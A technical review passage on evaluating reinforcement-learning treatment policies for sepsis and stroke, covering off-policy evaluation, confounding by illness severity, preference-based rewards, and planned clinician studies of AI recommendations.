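Since a hospital cannot simply try out a new policy, researchers have to estimate its effect from what clinicians did, which is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded stays that resemble what the policy would have done:

w = product over all steps of (policy's probability of the recorded action) / (clinicians' probability of it)

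The estimate is then Σ w G / Σ w, where G is the return of each stay.

If the policy always recommends a single action, any stay in which clinicians did something else even once gets a weight of zero. If clinicians have a 50% chance of choosing the recommended action at each of 13 steps, only one stay in 8,192 will match throughout. Gottesman and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that, on average, only 25 counted towards the estimate. Those patients' stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. In one of the estimates, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to do best, because the only patients who counted were those well enough to need neither.

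Even if no weight is zero, a few patients can dominate the estimate. Sun and Tang (2025) therefore report the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 give an effective sample size of only 100 / 66 ≈ 1.5. Sun and Tang also evaluate a softened policy that follows the clinicians' estimated probabilities 10% of the time, which avoids weights of zero.

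These estimates are more reliable for policies close to current practice. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, the policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 of 60 patient states and recommended their usual choice in another 22. The researchers estimated that the policy would reduce mortality from 3.8% to 2.2% among patients who passed through the remaining two states. The policy made only one yes-or-no decision a day for at most eight days, so it is far easier to evaluate than one that chooses among 25 options every four hours.

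Filling the gaps with a fitted model can greatly overestimate a policy's value. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, saving every patient would have given a value of about 50 at the usual length of stay, but the model-based estimate for their policy was about 70. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate Q-function for a fixed policy, tends to give lower estimates. Rhee (2026) found in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* that values taken directly from a trained policy's own Q-function were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

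Tan and colleagues did not use off-policy evaluation, because each of their policies was trained on a different reward. A value of 8 under one reward can't be compared with a value of 60 under another. But importance weights depend only on actions, so G could measure the same outcome for every policy, such as survival or support-free days. That would allow a comparison, although the effective sample size might still be tiny. Somebody would also have to choose the outcome, which is the kind of judgment the preferences were supposed to replace.

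In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez accept only rewards that lead to policies that can be evaluated with confidence from past data and that do not perform too differently from past behaviour.

### Comparing recommended and actual treatment

Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's treatment was from the policy's recommendations. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, from 0 to 4. If the policy recommends levels 2 and 1 and the clinician gives levels 4 and 0, the distance is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. They averaged the distance over each patient's stay and used regression to estimate how the average related to outcomes, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity.

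The table shows the change in each outcome for an increase of one standard deviation in distance. The figures for death are changes in log-odds.

| Policy trained on | Death, Boston | Support-free days, Boston | Hours to shock resolution, Boston | Death, Amsterdam | Support-free days, Amsterdam | Hours to shock resolution, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.84 | 7.8 | 0.54 | −0.59 | 5.6 |
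| Survival only | 0.50 | −0.62 | 5.1 | 0.58 | −0.52 | 4.4 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.50 | −0.64 | 5.4 | 0.60 | −0.47 | 4.2 |
| NEWS2 | 0.31 | −0.49 | 6.5 | 0.31 | −0.34 | 2.5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | −0.01 | 0.21 | −4.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −3.3 |

A log-odds increase of 0.48 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.6. Distance from the summary-based policy had about the same link with death as distance from the survival and SOFA policies, and stronger links with recovery. It also had the strongest link with the amount of treatment, at 61 mL of extra fluid per step, compared with 17 to 32 mL for the three other trained policies.

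The Amsterdam results came from 4,404 patients in a different hospital. Some variables were missing there, so Tan and colleagues trained a second reward model in Boston without them, then applied it unchanged in Amsterdam. They retrained the policies on the Amsterdam data, so the results test whether the reward model transfers but not whether a trained policy does. The summary-based policy again had the strongest links with recovery, but by smaller margins. For support-free days, its confidence interval overlapped the survival policy's.

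### How illness severity can produce the same result

These associations could arise even if following the policy would help nobody. If a policy recommends low doses, the patients furthest from its recommendations will be those who received high doses, and more of them will die because they were sicker.

Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated this with a similar but simpler method that plots mortality against the difference between recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses matched those of the policy being evaluated, but this is not strong evidence for the policy, because the curves had the same shape for random treatment and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

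Adjusting for initial severity removes some of this bias, but not the part caused by later changes in a patient's condition. Suppose two patients arrive with identical test results and one deteriorates after 30 hours. The clinician raises that patient's vasopressor dose, which moves the treatment further from a low-dose policy, and the patient dies. Tan and colleagues' regression attributes none of this to severity, because the two patients looked the same at the start.

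The recovery outcomes are also a problem because their definitions include treatment. A patient on vasopressors is in shock by definition and cannot have a support-free day. If a policy recommends few vasopressors, patients whose treatment was further from its recommendations will tend to have slower shock resolution and fewer support-free days, even if they needed the drugs. The link between distance from a policy and treatment intensity is also partly arithmetic, because distance from a policy that never treats measures the dose given.

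Tan and colleagues included random actions to rule out such effects and describe the associations as weak or inconsistent. However, distance from random actions was clearly associated with death in Amsterdam and with faster shock resolution in both hospitals, probably because this distance also depends on the dose. If the random dose is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 4, the average gap is 2 for a patient who received level 0 or 4, but 1.2 for one who received level 2. Distance from random actions is therefore larger for patients who received very low or very high doses.

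A policy that never treats would be a better control, because it would show how much of the result comes from recommending low doses. If its links with recovery were as strong as those of the summary-based policy, the summary-based policy's links would not be evidence that the preferences had improved treatment.

### When the reward itself reflects severity

Confounding can also affect what the policy learns. Gottesman and colleagues' policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because most such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died.

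Liu and colleagues found a related bias when an algorithm grouped patients into a limited number of states. If a state contains both mildly and severely ill patients, those who received less treatment will have better outcomes on average, so the policy will learn to treat too little. The researchers reduced this bias by grouping patients on combinations of variables closely related to treatment and outcome.

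Rhee shows how the reward can carry the same bias. He trained policies to prevent further strokes on the records of 44,894 patients, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. When the reward also penalised early deterioration, the policy appeared to outperform physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict disability from what was known before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the prediction and the actual outcome.

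Disability is scored from 0 to 6, where 6 is death. Suppose a severely ill patient has a predicted score of 4.2 and an actual score of 4, and a mildly ill patient has a predicted score of 0.9 and an actual score of 1. If the reward is minus the actual score divided by 6, the severely ill patient gets −0.67 and the mildly ill one gets −0.17. Subtracting each patient's predicted reward changes these to 0.03 and −0.02, because the severely ill patient did slightly better than predicted and the mildly ill one did slightly worse.

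When Rhee corrected both the disability reward and the deterioration penalty in this way, the apparent improvement fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The correction can also remove up to about 27% of a treatment's real effect, by his conservative estimate, but that is too little to explain the fall. He treats the correction as a stress test rather than a way to prove what a treatment does.

The E-value, a common check, would have missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. *ABC'S of AI* gives the example of 1.46 when discussing a study on when to start vasopressin, which means that a fairly weak factor could be enough. Rhee's uncorrected result had an E-value of about 18, which made it seem very safe, but the problem came from initial severity, which was in the records and affected the result through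 the reward.

Discharge-summary scores may have the same weakness. The language model had to rate the absolute quality of each outcome, not whether the patient did better than expected. When a mildly ill patient with a score of 5 is paired with a severely ill one with a score of 2, the reward model can learn that the first patient's lighter treatment was better. The reward model gave lower rewards to higher doses in less severe cases, which could reflect either real harm from overtreatment or clinicians giving higher doses to patients who were sicker than their SOFA scores indicated.

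Rhee's test would be easy to adapt by subtracting a predicted score for each patient before forming the pairs. Another option is to pair only patients who were equally ill on arrival. Neither would help with information missing from the record, such as a clinician's impression that a patient is about to collapse. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, says that the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true.

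### Whose preferences the labels express

A discharge summary gives a clinician's account of what happened, and the scoring instructions add the researchers' view of a good outcome. The patient may judge the outcome differently. One patient might accept lasting dependence on a ventilator to live longer, while another would not.

Each patient in a clinical trial experiences only one course of treatment and cannot compare it with another. Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) object to trajectory comparisons for this reason in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Other people can compare different patients, as Tan and colleagues' language model in effect did, but the resulting reward is then the same for every patient.

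Latent utility Q-learning instead estimates how much weight each patient gives to several outcomes, using questionnaires or satisfaction ratings. It predicts the outcomes of each treatment separately and combines the two:

expected utility = (patient's estimated weights) · (expected outcomes of the treatment)

Suppose one treatment for back pain scores 8 for physical function and 4 for pain relief, and another scores 5 and 9. A patient who weights function at 0.7 and pain relief at 0.3 should choose the first, by 6.8 to 6.2. With the weights reversed, the second is better, by 7.8 to 5.2.

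The two parts can be estimated separately only if the questionnaires and medical history capture everything about a patient's preferences that affects treatment or outcome. Zitovsky and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on a back-pain trial. It would be harder to use in intensive care, where many patients are too ill to answer questions.

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses open disagreement between groups. PiPrO combines a score from a community perspective with one from a physician's, using a single weight. If the community score is 0.8, the physician score is 0.4 and the community's weight is 0.25, the result is 0.5. In simulations, the learned weight moved towards physicians when community feedback became noisier, and towards the community when physician feedback became more biased.

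This makes the compromise visible, unlike a reward fitted to pooled comparisons. But a group's feedback may be noisy because its members find the questions harder to answer, which is not a good reason to give their values less weight. PiPrO also predicts a clinical outcome rather than a sequence of treatments, and Templin and colleagues have not yet tested it with real community members.

### Safeguards and tests with clinicians

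Tan and colleagues describe their system as support for clinicians, who would remain responsible for treatment. They required the language model to give a short reason for every score and to decline to score summaries with too little information. They acknowledge that the model may have its own biases, that patients with usable summaries may not be typical, and that their results are associations. They call for testing the system before any clinical use, first in simulation and then in silent deployment, where its recommendations do not affect care.

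Researchers can also check a policy for dangerous recommendations without estimating its overall effect. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards and checked the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis policy, against them. Such checks can catch obvious mistakes, but a policy can pass them and still be worse than current care.

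No prospective study appears to have tested a treatment policy trained on preferences, and no study appears to have trained one using clinicians' comparisons of pairs of patient trajectories. More broadly, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

The nearest examples test other kinds of policy, such as the AI Clinician, which learned from patient survival rather than preferences. In an earlier study, off-duty clinicians reviewed its recommendations for batches of patient data. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* study would run the AI Clinician in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with an estimated 64 participants, including doctors and patients. The study is designed to test feasibility before a larger randomised trial, and a copy of its registry entry from early 2026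 listed it as not yet enrolling.

A trial record reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania survey with a target of 350 clinicians. Each clinician reviews eight cases of sepsis and acute lung failure, four with the treatment that the real clinician chose and four with an AI system's recommendation. They judge whether the treatment is safe and appropriate and guess where it came from. The record includes no results. The survey would collect real clinicians' judgments of AI recommendations, but not pairwise comparisons, because the clinicians rate one treatment at a time.
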